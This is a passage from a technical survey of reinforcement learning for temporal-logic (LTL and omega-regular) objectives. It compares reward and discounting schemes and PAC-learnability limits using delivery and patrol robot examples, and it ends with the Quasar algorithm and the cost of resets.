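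A designer could also change the environment the agent learns in, for instance by adding states or ending runs at random. Alur and colleagues allow any change that a simulator can make without knowing the probabilities. They left open whether some such change always makes the optimal policy for a reward optimal for the formula. They ruled out a stronger property they call robustness, which requires every policy close enough to optimal for the discounted reward to also be close to optimal for the formula. This result applies to changes in which each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one.

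The patrol task shows why robustness fails. If every lap passes the stairwell and the risk is exactly zero, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the risk is one in a million per lap, the probability is 0. A discounted reward hardly changes between these two cases, so it cannot reflect the drop from 1 to 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes reachability as the core of all LTL learning, because an algorithm that is sure to find the best policy for reachability in the long run yields an algorithm that does the same for every LTL formula.

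### Paying for accepting visits

For a task without an end, the designer can reward the events that must occur infinitely often for the automaton to accept the run. Sadigh and colleagues did this in 2014 with a Rabin automaton, giving a negative reward for E in each pair (E, F), which the run should eventually stop visiting, and a positive reward for F. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues showed that the policy that earns the most reward may not satisfy the formula with probability 1, even when another policy does. This can happen if the automaton has several pairs, or if the product has rejecting end components, which are regions where the agent can stay forever without satisfying the condition.

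Rejecting regions make the reward hard to choose. Suppose the formula GF b ∧ FG ¬k requires a robot to visit the bay infinitely often and, from some point on, to stay out of the kitchen. The robot earns 1 at the bay and loses c in the kitchen. A short lap takes 2 steps, but in one lap out of ten a locked door sends the robot through the kitchen. A long lap takes 5 steps and avoids the kitchen. A robot that keeps to short laps enters the kitchen infinitely often and satisfies the formula with probability 0. But short laps earn (1 − 0.1c)/2 per step on average and long laps earn 1/5, so long laps earn more only if c exceeds 6. If the door is locked once in 1,000 laps, c must exceed 600. Several pairs add another problem, because a state can belong to E in one pair and to F in another.

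Limit-deterministic Büchi automata have no negative set. In their 2018 method, Hasanbeig and colleagues gave a fixed positive reward for reaching an accepting state. They later used an accepting frontier, a list of the sets of states that the run still has to visit in the current round. The agent earns the reward when it reaches a set on the list. The method then removes that set, and restores the full list once the agent has visited every set. The patrolling robot would earn the reward at the shelf and the bay in turn, and nothing for staying at either.

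Alur and colleagues note that a fixed reward for accepting states does not always preserve the best policy when the discount factor is below 1. In the patrol, the robot receives the same stream of rewards after reaching the shelf, whichever route it took. The short route reaches the shelf three steps sooner, but only with probability 1 − h, so the agent chooses correctly only if γ³ > 1 − h, the same threshold as for the delivery.

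Rewarding visits to accepting states also rewards runs that fail later. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) tests this on a small grid. From the start, one direction leads through several accepting states into a dead end. The other leads to a gate that sends the agent at random either to failure or towards a place where it can satisfy the formula for ever. The best policy takes the gate, but the dead-end path gives reward sooner and more reliably. Learning with the frontier reward did not converge to the best policy there.

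### Discounting by progress instead of time

Hahn and colleagues avoid penalising delay by turning the task into a reachability problem. They add one target state to the product. After each accepting transition, the run moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ and continues with probability ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the target. A run with n accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1 − ζⁿ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1.

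In the delivery example, the long route is then optimal for every ζ, as it should be. If every step after delivery counts as accepting, the long route reaches the target with probability 1 and the short route with probability 0.9, however long each takes.

The remaining error concerns runs that earn some accepting transitions and then fail. Consider the patrol in which the robot must pass the stairwell on every lap, so that its true satisfaction probability is 0. It survives a lap with probability 0.9 and then moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ, or starts another lap. Its total probability of reaching the target is

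0.9(1 − ζ) / (1 − 0.9ζ).

This is 0.47 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.08 for ζ = 0.99. But if the risk per lap is 0.001 instead of 0.1, it is 0.91 for ζ = 0.99, and the agent would prefer this patrol, which is certain to fail eventually, to a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Hahn and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only for ζ above a threshold. Alur and colleagues point out that this threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and that in practice people choose a large default.

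A large ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99 the robot makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the target. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that their earlier translation therefore needs long training episodes. Their remedy pays the agent along the way and uses what they call a biased discount, which shrinks later rewards only at steps that earn a reward. If each accepting transition pays 1 − ζ and multiplies everything after it by ζ, then n of them pay

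(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − ζⁿ,

which is the old probability of reaching the target. Voloshin and colleagues' eventual discounting, from 2023, follows the same principle. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) describes it as discounting only strictly positive rewards and notes that it, too, needs a suitable discount factor.

Q-learning can go wrong when later rewards are not discounted. Suppose the robot can wait at the dock and every entry in its table starts at 1. Waiting leads back to the dock, so Q-learning moves the entry for waiting towards the largest entry at the dock, which is 1, and the entry never falls. Bozkurt and colleagues give this as a reason to use discounting. Even with the correct values, the robot may wait forever. If the long route succeeds with probability 1, so does waiting one step and then taking it. Both actions therefore have value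 1, and a robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait at every step and never deliver anything.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues restore a small cost of delay. Their reward is 1 − γ_B in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is γ_B in an accepting state and γ elsewhere, with both below 1. As γ approaches 1, γ_B must approach 1 as well, but much more slowly, so that

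(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0.

Under this condition, they prove that the value of every policy that looks only at the current pair converges to its satisfaction probability.

The patrol shows why the two factors must differ. Suppose the robot travels safely between shelf and bay, a lap takes 2 steps, and arriving at the bay counts as accepting. The value V of being at the bay satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ V, so

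V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ).

If both factors are 0.99, V is only 0.50, and it drops to 0.10 if the lap takes 10 steps, although the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 in both cases. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, which would raise the two values to 0.999 and 0.991. With these settings, the long route from the dock has a value of 0.999 and the short route 0.899, close to their true probabilities of satisfying the formula, 1 and 0.9.

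The best policy is correct once γ passes a threshold below 1. The proof relies on the product having finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current pair. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two such policies. When every value is within d/2 of the corresponding probability, the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability. In the delivery example, d is at most h, so the threshold again depends on the danger. The condition γ³ > 1 − h still applies, but γ = 0.99999 satisfies it for any h above about 0.00003.

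A learning algorithm that allows only one discount factor can still use this scheme. Alur and colleagues show that a smaller discount factor in some states is equivalent to a chance that the run ends there. They use the largest factor, γ_max, everywhere, multiply the rewards in a state s by γ_max/γ(s), and end the run from s with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. With the settings above, each visit to an accepting state would end the run with a probability of about 0.01.

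Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. To satisfy the formula, the robot must settle in either of two safe places and never enter an unsafe cell. The shortest route to a safe place had a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the robot had learned a detour that reaches a safe place with probability 1. Its estimated probabilities were least accurate next to the unsafe cells, where a single episode returns either about 1 or 0. In their second experiment, a robot had to move between a charger and a baby, and fetch an adult if it woke the baby. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940.

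Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, warn that a value of γ so close to 1 slows convergence and can make learning unstable. They add that a neural network may lack the resolution to tell the best action from the next best. In the delivery example, waiting one step at the dock lowers the value of the long route by about 0.04 at γ = 0.95, but by only 0.00001 at γ = 0.99999. With a table, the robot can eventually learn this smaller difference, but a neural network's error could easily hide it, and the robot might then keep waiting.

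### Calculating the parameters from known bounds

Shao and Kwiatkowska try to determine how large the parameters must be. They extend the product with a counter that records the number of accepting visits so far, up to a maximum K. An accepting visit gives a reward R that may depend on the counter but never exceeds a limit U. The discount factor is 1 − R at that visit and γ at all other steps. With K = 0 and U = 1 − γ_B, this is Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme. In Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments, the reward grows in proportion to the counter, so the first few accepting visits, which may lead to a dead end, give very little reward. The table of values leaves out the counter, so the agent does not have to learn a separate entry for each count.

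Their proof uses three quantities, which depend on the policy:

- C₀, the expected number of accepting visits before the run enters a region where it must fail
- C₁, the expected number of non-accepting visits before it enters a region where it must succeed
- N, the expected number of steps between accepting visits once it is there

Shao and Kwiatkowska choose U = 1/C₀, which limits the credit to failing runs, and γ = 1 − 1/(C₀N + C₁), which limits the loss from delay. The designer usually doesn't know C₀, C₁ or N, but upper bounds are enough. They bound C₀ and C₁ by |S|/p_min and N by |S|, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability.

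For the delivery robot, |S| = 7 and p_min = 0.1. This gives a bound of 70 for C₀ and C₁, so U = 1/70 and γ = 1 − 1/(70 × 7 + 70) = 0.9982. With h = 0.01, γ is 0.99982. Both are above the thresholds calculated earlier, 0.9655 and 0.9967. But p_min in this example is h, which the robot does not know. The designer needs only a lower bound on h, but if that bound is wrong, the robot can still choose the wrong route.

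The bounds are also too small for some MDPs. Suppose an accepting region has two states, and in one of them the robot waits for a lift that comes with probability 0.01 at each step. The expected time between accepting visits is about 100 steps, but the bound is 2. Or suppose the robot must pass ten doors in a row, and each sends it back to the start with probability 0.5. On average it needs about 2,000 door attempts, but |S|/p_min is about 20. A designer who relies on these bounds should first check that the environment has no such long waits or repeated setbacks.

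In the experiments, Shao and Kwiatkowska used U = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. They updated the entries for every automaton state at once, which they call counterfactual imagining. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate the exact probability that each learned policy satisfies the formula, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Measuring this probability is a better test than comparing rewards, since a policy can earn a high reward without satisfying the formula.

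One environment was an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The agent had to keep returning to one of two camps without ever falling into a hole. The versions with counterfactual imagining found the best policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In a larger office environment, learning took 96.8 seconds to converge with the counter alone, 70.2 with counterfactual imagining alone, and 27.5 with both. On the gate grid, learning failed with U = 0.5 or with γ = 0.9, but the more cautious settings U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did not hurt learning. These experiments used small environments and tables of values, so they do not test the problem neural networks have with high discount factors.

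### Averaging the reward over an endless run

A designer can avoid discounting by using the limit-average reward, which is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. A delay of a few steps does not change this average. For reachability, the reward is 0 until the agent reaches the target and 1 at every step afterward. For safety, it is 1 at every step until a violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues prove that the expected average then equals the satisfaction probability for every policy. The designer has no parameter to set. In the delivery example, the long route averages 1 and the short route 0.9, whatever the value of h.

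Tasks such as GF b are harder. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each visit to the bay. A policy that makes a lap every 2 steps forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise falls, averages 0.45 per step. A policy that always makes a lap every 10 steps averages only 0.1, although it is more likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose only input is labels can solve this problem for all MDPs, because a machine with finitely many states cannot distinguish visits that become very rare from visits that stop. They leave open whether a machine that also takes the agent's states and actions as input could do it.

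*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that a reward can make the agent satisfy the formula, but not if it depends only on the current transition, even when the designer knows all the probabilities. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits earn the same long-run average reward, because both end up repeating the same movement for ever. The reward therefore also has to depend on a memory of whether the visit has taken place.

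The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The designer can then find the accepting end components in advance and pick smaller ones inside them that contain only one action per state. In the patrol example, such a component consists of "at the shelf, go to the bay" and "at the bay, go to the shelf". The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows these instructions, and 0 forever once it departs from them. Without this rule, the robot could get the full average reward by standing at the shelf, which lies inside the accepting component. A robot that patrols correctly averages 1 per step, however long its laps are.

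If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred and works out the components from this record. Suppose the robot has to pass the stairwell on every lap but has not fallen yet. The laps look like a safe component in the record, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. The first fall adds a new transition, and the reward is 0 from then on. The robot is certain to fall eventually, and the finite number of rewards given by mistake before the fall does not affect the average reward over an infinite run. That average is therefore 0, which is the correct satisfaction probability.

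The translation works for every finite MDP and every omega-regular objective. A policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. The machine needs a large memory because it has a state for each possible set of observed transitions. The delivery example has only 9 possible transitions, but they form 2⁹ = 512 sets. A list of observed transitions is also a partial model of the environment, although it contains no probabilities.

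The agent still has to maximise the average reward. The 2024 algorithm solves, with increasing accuracy, a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, … From some k onwards its policies are optimal with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance how large this k is. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* points out that the method has no implementation, so its speed in practice is unknown.

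### Learning without starting again

Most of these methods train in episodes, after which the robot returns to its starting position. Kazemi and colleagues instead study an agent that learns over one uninterrupted run. They use Differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate r̄ of the average reward per step beside the usual table. After each move from s to s′ with reward R, the agent calculates

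δ = R − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is the step size and η is a positive constant. An entry now measures how much better or worse an action is than the average. If the best policy earns 1 every two steps, r̄ approaches 0.5.

The existing proof that r̄ converges to the best possible average assumes that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The product with an automaton often breaks this assumption, because the automaton can enter a "failed" state that it never leaves. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the formulae to absolute liveness properties, those for which φ is equivalent to F φ. No finite stretch of bad behaviour can violate such a formula. They build a reward machine that keeps the product communicating. They later extended their results to weakly communicating MDPs, which may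 also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good. In their experiments, the method reliably found the best policies in uninterrupted runs, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

GF p ∧ GF b is an absolute liveness property. The stairwell ban, G ¬w, is not, and neither is the delivery formula φ, because a fall at step 1 violates it permanently. The designer could replace φ with F φ, which requires only that the robot make a clean delivery from some point on. If somebody returns the robot to the dock after each fall, the short route then satisfies F φ with probability 1, whatever the value of h. The restriction to absolute liveness properties makes learning without resets possible by excluding failures that cannot be undone.

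### A formula beside an ordinary reward

A designer may care about energy or speed as well as satisfying the formula, and can rank these aims instead of adding them together. Kazemi and colleagues' second algorithm does this for absolute liveness formulae. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, it looks for one with the highest average of a separate reward. This is called a lexicographic objective because a dictionary also compares second letters only when the first letters agree.

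A strict ranking can make the formula constrain the robot too much or too little. If the delivery formula came first and speed second, the robot would take the long route on every trip, even if the short one had only a one-in-a-billion risk. The opposite problem can arise in endless tasks. Suppose the robot has to patrol infinitely often and earns 1 for every step it spends at its charger. If it makes one 10-step lap in every 100 steps, it averages 0.9, and with one lap in every 10,000 steps it averages 0.999. Both policies satisfy GF p ∧ GF b with probability 1, so the second ranks higher even though the robot hardly patrols. The designer could require a lap at least every 50 steps, but the formula would then no longer be an absolute liveness property, because a missed deadline would violate it at a definite step.

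Adding the two aims together requires a weight. Suppose each step of a trip gives a reward of −1, a fall ends the trip, and satisfying the delivery formula gives a reward of λ. The short route takes 1.9 steps on average and earns 0.9λ − 1.9, while the long route earns λ − 5. The two are equal at λ = 31, and the robot always takes the short route if λ is lower and the long route if it is higher. For h = 0.01 they are equal at λ = 301, so a suitable weight depends on the unknown danger, just as a suitable penalty did.

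A constraint sets the acceptable risk directly, but no fixed weight makes the coin toss that met the earlier limit of 0.95 better than every other way of choosing between the routes. At λ = 31 every mixture of the two routes earns the same, including always taking the short route. Algorithms for constrained problems therefore usually adjust the weight during training, raising it when the estimated risk is above the limit and lowering it when it is below.

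The table compares the schemes for formulae that are the whole objective.

| Scheme | Automaton | Parameter to set | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 on completion | Finite automaton, for co-safe formulae | γ | The best policy only if γ is above an unknown threshold |
| Rabin-pair rewards of Sadigh and colleagues | Deterministic Rabin | Size of both rewards, γ | Can fail with rejecting end components or several pairs |
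| Accepting frontier of Hasanbeig and colleagues | Limit-deterministic Büchi | Size of the reward, γ | Can favour the wrong policy when γ is below 1 |
| Added target state of Hahn and colleagues | Limit-deterministic Büchi | ζ | The best policy for ζ above an unknown threshold |
| Biased discount of Hahn and colleagues | Büchi, good for MDPs | Discount at accepting transitions | Similar to the added target state, with earlier rewards |
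| Eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues | Büchi | γ, applied only to positive rewards | The best policy only for a suitable γ |
| Two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues | Limit-deterministic Büchi | γ and γ_B | The best policy for γ above an unknown threshold |
| Counter of Shao and Kwiatkowska | Limit-deterministic Büchi | U, γ and K | The best policy if U and γ respect correct bounds on the MDP |
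| Limit-average machine of *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* | Deterministic Rabin | None that depends on the MDP | The best policy in the limit, with exponential memory |
| Uninterrupted learning of Kazemi and colleagues | Büchi, good for MDPs | Step sizes α and η | Convergence for absolute liveness in weakly communicating MDPs |

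## How many trials learning needs

Most guarantees for these reward schemes assume that learning never ends. Anyone training a real robot has to stop at some point and needs to know how good the policy is by then. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee covers this case. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

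Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted rewards and for rewards added up over a fixed number of steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for LTL, they exist only for finitary formulae. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. "Reach the bay within 20 steps without falling" is finitary. The delivery formula is not, because the robot can wait at the dock for any length of time and still deliver the parcel. The patrol formula and the plain stairwell ban G ¬w are not finitary either.

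The theorem concerns a single N that works for every MDP of a given size, so it does not mean that every robot learns slowly. With h = 0.1, 44 trips by the short route include at least one fall with probability 99%. But the robot does not know h, so it cannot know that 44 trips are enough. If h were 0.001, the chance of a fall in 44 trips would be only about 4%.

### Two places to wait

Suppose the robot has finished its deliveries and must wait forever, either in an alcove or on the landing at the top of the stairs. The formula is G ¬w. The alcove is safe, but on the landing the robot slips into the stairwell with probability 0.00001 at each step. It survives n steps there with probability 0.99999ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Waiting in the alcove therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1, while waiting on the landing satisfies it with probability 0.

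If the robot tries the landing for 10,000 steps, it sees no slip with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. Its experience is then the same as in a mirror-image building where the landing is safe and the alcove is dangerous. Since the right choice in one building is wrong in the other, any rule for choosing from this evidence is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. In that building, the robot chooses wrongly with probability at least ½ × 0.905, or about 0.45.

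With a slip chance of p and N steps, the same argument gives a failure probability of at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.00001 and δ = 0.1, that is about 161,000 steps, and for a slip chance a hundred times smaller it is about 16 million. Since the slip chance can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every building.

Yang and colleagues derive this bound from a similar pair of MDPs in which the agent has to reach a goal. One action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, while the other leads to a trap with probability p. The two MDPs differ only in which action is which. To extend the result to other formulae, they use an infinite trace whose verdict can still change after any number of steps. For example, a robot that waits for ever satisfies G ¬w and violates F b, but at any point a fall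 would reverse the first verdict and an arrival at the bay would reverse the second. Every formula that is not finitary has such a trace, and Yang and colleagues use it to label the states of their two MDPs, so that a learner for the formula would also have to tell the MDPs apart. The proof still works if the learner can sample any action in any state, so a more flexible simulator does not remove the limit.

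They also ran several existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, on the goal-and-trap example. They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and allowed between 10 and 100,000 steps. For each algorithm, the number of steps needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

### Why discounted rewards escape the limit

Discounting makes the danger on the landing almost irrelevant. Suppose the robot earns 1 − γ at every step until it falls. With γ = 0.99, waiting in the alcove has value 1 and waiting on the landing has value 0.999. A learner that has never seen a slip and picks the landing loses only 0.001, so for most practical purposes its policy is still within ε of the best.

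*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turned this observation into a general condition. An objective gives each infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee. The proof cuts each run off after H steps and applies an existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length. If a program can also calculate the score to any accuracy, the objective is computable. A program can then find H, so the learning procedure can run on a computer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and colleagues conjecture that it covers most, if not all, PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

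G ¬w fails the condition because a run that has been safe for H steps may score 1 or 0 depending on what happens later. The discounted version meets it because the scores of two runs that agree for H steps differ by at most γᴴ. For γ = 0.99, the smallest H that keeps this difference within ε = 0.01 is 459.

The condition also covers reward machines with discounting and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. However, the guarantee then applies to the discounted reward, and no discounted reward matches the formula in every building. Moving γ closer to 1 brings the reward closer to the formula but slows learning. At γ = 0.99999, the landing has a value of only 0.5, so a learner must detect the slips to get within 0.01 of the best value, and H grows to about 461,000 steps.

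The 2023 definition of PAC-learnable requires only that the number of steps be finite. The general proof treats every possible history as a separate state. With 4 states, 2 actions and H = 459, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ histories, so the proof alone is little help in estimating how long a practical algorithm would take.

### What extra knowledge buys

A finite bound becomes possible if the designer can provide some information about the environment in advance, such as a list of the transitions that can occur, without their probabilities. Knowing that a robot on the landing can slip and one in the alcove cannot would settle the waiting problem without any trials. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023), Fu and Topcu based a PAC algorithm for LTL on such a list in 2014.

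Another possibility is to assume that every nonzero transition probability is at least p_min. A long run without a slip is then evidence of safety, because if slips are possible, the probability of n steps without one is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.00001, this bound falls to 1% after about 461,000 steps.

Perez and colleagues measure how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour by its ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has entered a region it never leaves and visited every state there twice. An MDP's recurrence time is the largest such time over all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. On the landing, the region is the stairwell, so the robot has to fall before it shows its long-term behaviour. For ε = 0.05, the recurrence time is about 300,000 steps.

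A designer who knows only p_min can calculate an upper bound on T:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This allows for the worst case, in which the agent must follow one particular path through all the states and each step has probability p_min. For the waiting robot, which has four states, the bound is about 3 × 10²¹ steps, but the true value is about 300,000.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, is model-based. It counts how often the agent has tried each state-action pair and calls a pair "known" after k tries. Each round has three steps:

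1. The algorithm builds a model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs and assumes that every unknown pair leads straight to success.
2. It computes the best policy in this model and follows it for T steps from the starting state.
3. It updates the counts, and stops if the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The optimistic assumption sends the agent towards pairs it has seldom tried. With ε′ = ε/(|S|T) and δ′ = δ/(|S||A|), Perez and colleagues set

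k = ln(2/δ′) / (2ε′²)

and prove that the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps spent on clearly worse policies grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16.

Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For a policy within 0.3 of the best, the formula for k gives about 71 million tries of each state-action pair. Learning took about 40 minutes, and every observed run found an optimal policy. They conclude that k may be much larger than necessary. In a second example, a chain of 8 states, a small k was usually enough.

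Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee use a different quantity, the expected conditional distance, in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (2024). It is the expected number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it. For the delivery robot, the distance is 5 by the long route. If the distance is L, at most a share L/H of the successful runs can take longer than H steps, because otherwise their average would exceed L. With L = 5, cutting every run off after 100 steps therefore lowers the success probability by at most 0.05, and it gives the task a fixed length. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extend the idea to games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. Their bound is polynomial in the size of the game and the distance, even when the players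 use separate algorithms and do not share what they see. The players do have to cooperate during training, because an opponent who always made one obviously bad move would end each game before the learner had seen anything useful.

All of these quantities depend on the environment the robot is supposed to learn about. If travel times are the main uncertainty, a designer might get a distance from the floor plan. A trustworthy p_min is harder to find because it requires a lower bound on the probability of accidents nobody has yet seen.

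### Weaker promises

An algorithm can also bound its error after learning instead of guaranteeing a particular accuracy in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a fixed time and returns a policy with a bound ε on its error, though this bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

Regret is the total loss during learning compared with always following the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of trips, the average loss per trip tends to 0. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues published an LTL algorithm with this type of guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* objects that such a guarantee still allows the learner to use bad policies infinitely often. For example, a delivery robot that took the short, dangerous route on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose 0.1 in success probability each time. After n trips its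 total loss would be about 0.1√n, so its average loss would tend to 0, but it would never stop taking that route.

An asymptotic guarantee requires the policy itself to become optimal in the limit, with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, by Palasamudram and colleagues, gives a model-based algorithm that achieves this by guessing p_min. At each stage k, the algorithm sets the guess for p_min, the error and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates enough runs to meet that error and failure probability if the guess is correct, calculates lower and upper bounds on each state's chance of reaching the target, and extracts a policy.

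A wrong guess matters most when the algorithm has to decide whether the robot is stuck. Suppose the robot is waiting for a lift that comes with probability 0.00001 at each step. The algorithm concludes that waiting leads nowhere once it has seen n waits without a lift, where

n ≥ ln δ_C / ln(1 − 1/2ᵏ)

and δ_C is the accepted chance of error. With δ_C = 0.01, stage 11 requires only 9,430 waits. The probability that no lift comes in that time is 0.91, so the algorithm will probably give up on a lift that is certain to arrive eventually. At stage 17 the guess finally drops below 0.00001. The algorithm then requires about 604,000 waits, and the lift fails to come in that time with probability only 0.002.

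Once the guess is small enough, stage k fails with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The error 1/2ᵏ also eventually drops below the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best, and from then on any deterministic policy within that error of optimal must be optimal. The gap is 0.1 for the delivery robot, so stage 4 is late enough for both conditions. But the robot is not given the gap, and the paper's general lower bound on it, for 7 states, 2 actions and probabilities in tenths, is about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹. The error does not drop below that until stage 136.

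On nine standard benchmarks, the policy became optimal at stage 2 in the median case. On the benchmark that models philosophers sharing forks at a table, the bounds began to close only around stage 16. The algorithm had the right policy for most of that time, but the bounds were too far apart to confirm it. The implementation departs from the theory to save time. The proof assumes that the probability of a run at stage k showing a given transition may be as low as (μ/(2ᵏ|A|))^|S|, where μ is the probability of a random action. For the delivery robot at stage 4, with μ = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per run.

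### Quasar

Chang and Bansal drop the model altogether. Their undiscounted form of Q-learning is called Quasar. Entries for target states are fixed at 1, entries for other states where a run ends are fixed at 0, and all the rest start at 0. After each move the agent updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The table holds |S||A| numbers, while a model can require |S|²|A|. Chang and Bansal claim to have the first model-free algorithm with an asymptotic guarantee for reachability, on the class of MDPs it covers.

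Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks the errors at every update. Quasar's proof replaces discounting with the time until the run ends. Let T(s) be the expected number of steps from s to the end of the run under the policy that delays it the longest. Suppose the error of every entry for a state s is at most c × T(s), for some number c. One step uses up one unit of time, so after any action the expected value of T at the next state is at most T(s) − 1. An exact update, which averages over all possible next states, therefore leaves an error of at most c × (T(s) − 1). Relative to T(s), the error has shrunk by the factor

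1 − 1/T(s).

For the delivery robot, T is largest at the dock, where the long route takes 5 steps. Each full round of exact updates therefore shrinks the scaled errors to at most 0.8 of their previous size. The real algorithm uses only one sampled outcome at a time, but the sampling noise averages out if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

If the robot could wait at the dock forever, T would be infinite there and the factor would be 1. The proof therefore excludes end components outside the states where a run ends. Three of the nine benchmarks contained such components, and Chang and Bansal collapsed them before training.

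They tested a forward version, which updates each entry as the agent moves, and a backward version, which waits until the episode ends and then updates the entries in reverse order. Updating in reverse lets a success at the end affect the whole path at once. The table gives the median number of samples needed to bring the estimate for the starting state within 0.01 of the true value and keep it there, over five runs of up to 36 hours each.

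| Benchmark | Best probability | Quasar, backward | Quasar, forward | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| consensus.2 | 1 | 100 | not reached | not reached |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not reached | not reached |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | not reached |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached | not reached |
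| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | not reached |

The smallest counts are weak evidence that Quasar learns quickly. Quasar uses α = 1 on the first visit to a pair, so one successful run sets every entry along its path to 1. This is correct when the best probability is 1. But if the delivery robot's first trip by the short route succeeds, that entry also becomes 1, although the true value is 0.9. After that, the entry is the fraction of crossings that succeeded, so it stays at 1 until the first fall. The single sample for zeroconf is also weak evidence, because the estimate starts at 0 and the true value is 0.00002. The pacman and csma results are better evidence of how fast Quasar learns probabilities that are neither 0 nor 1. It needed 10,000 samples for pacman and 10 million for csma.

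The staged algorithm also produces bounds on its error, and Quasar does not. In the experiments, Chang and Bansal decided when to stop Quasar by comparing its table with the correct values, which they had calculated beforehand. A user without those values would not know when to stop.

### The cost of a reset

These results assume that the agent can start again. Yang and colleagues let the learner return to the initial state whenever it likes, ω-PAC begins every run there, and Quasar and the staged algorithm both use a simulator that allows the same resets. A simulated robot that falls down the stairs is back at the dock in the next step, whereas in a real building somebody has to retrieve it and perhaps repair it. The 71 million tries per pair that ω-PAC's formula requires on the small grid are feasible only because simulated moves and resets take nothing but computing time.

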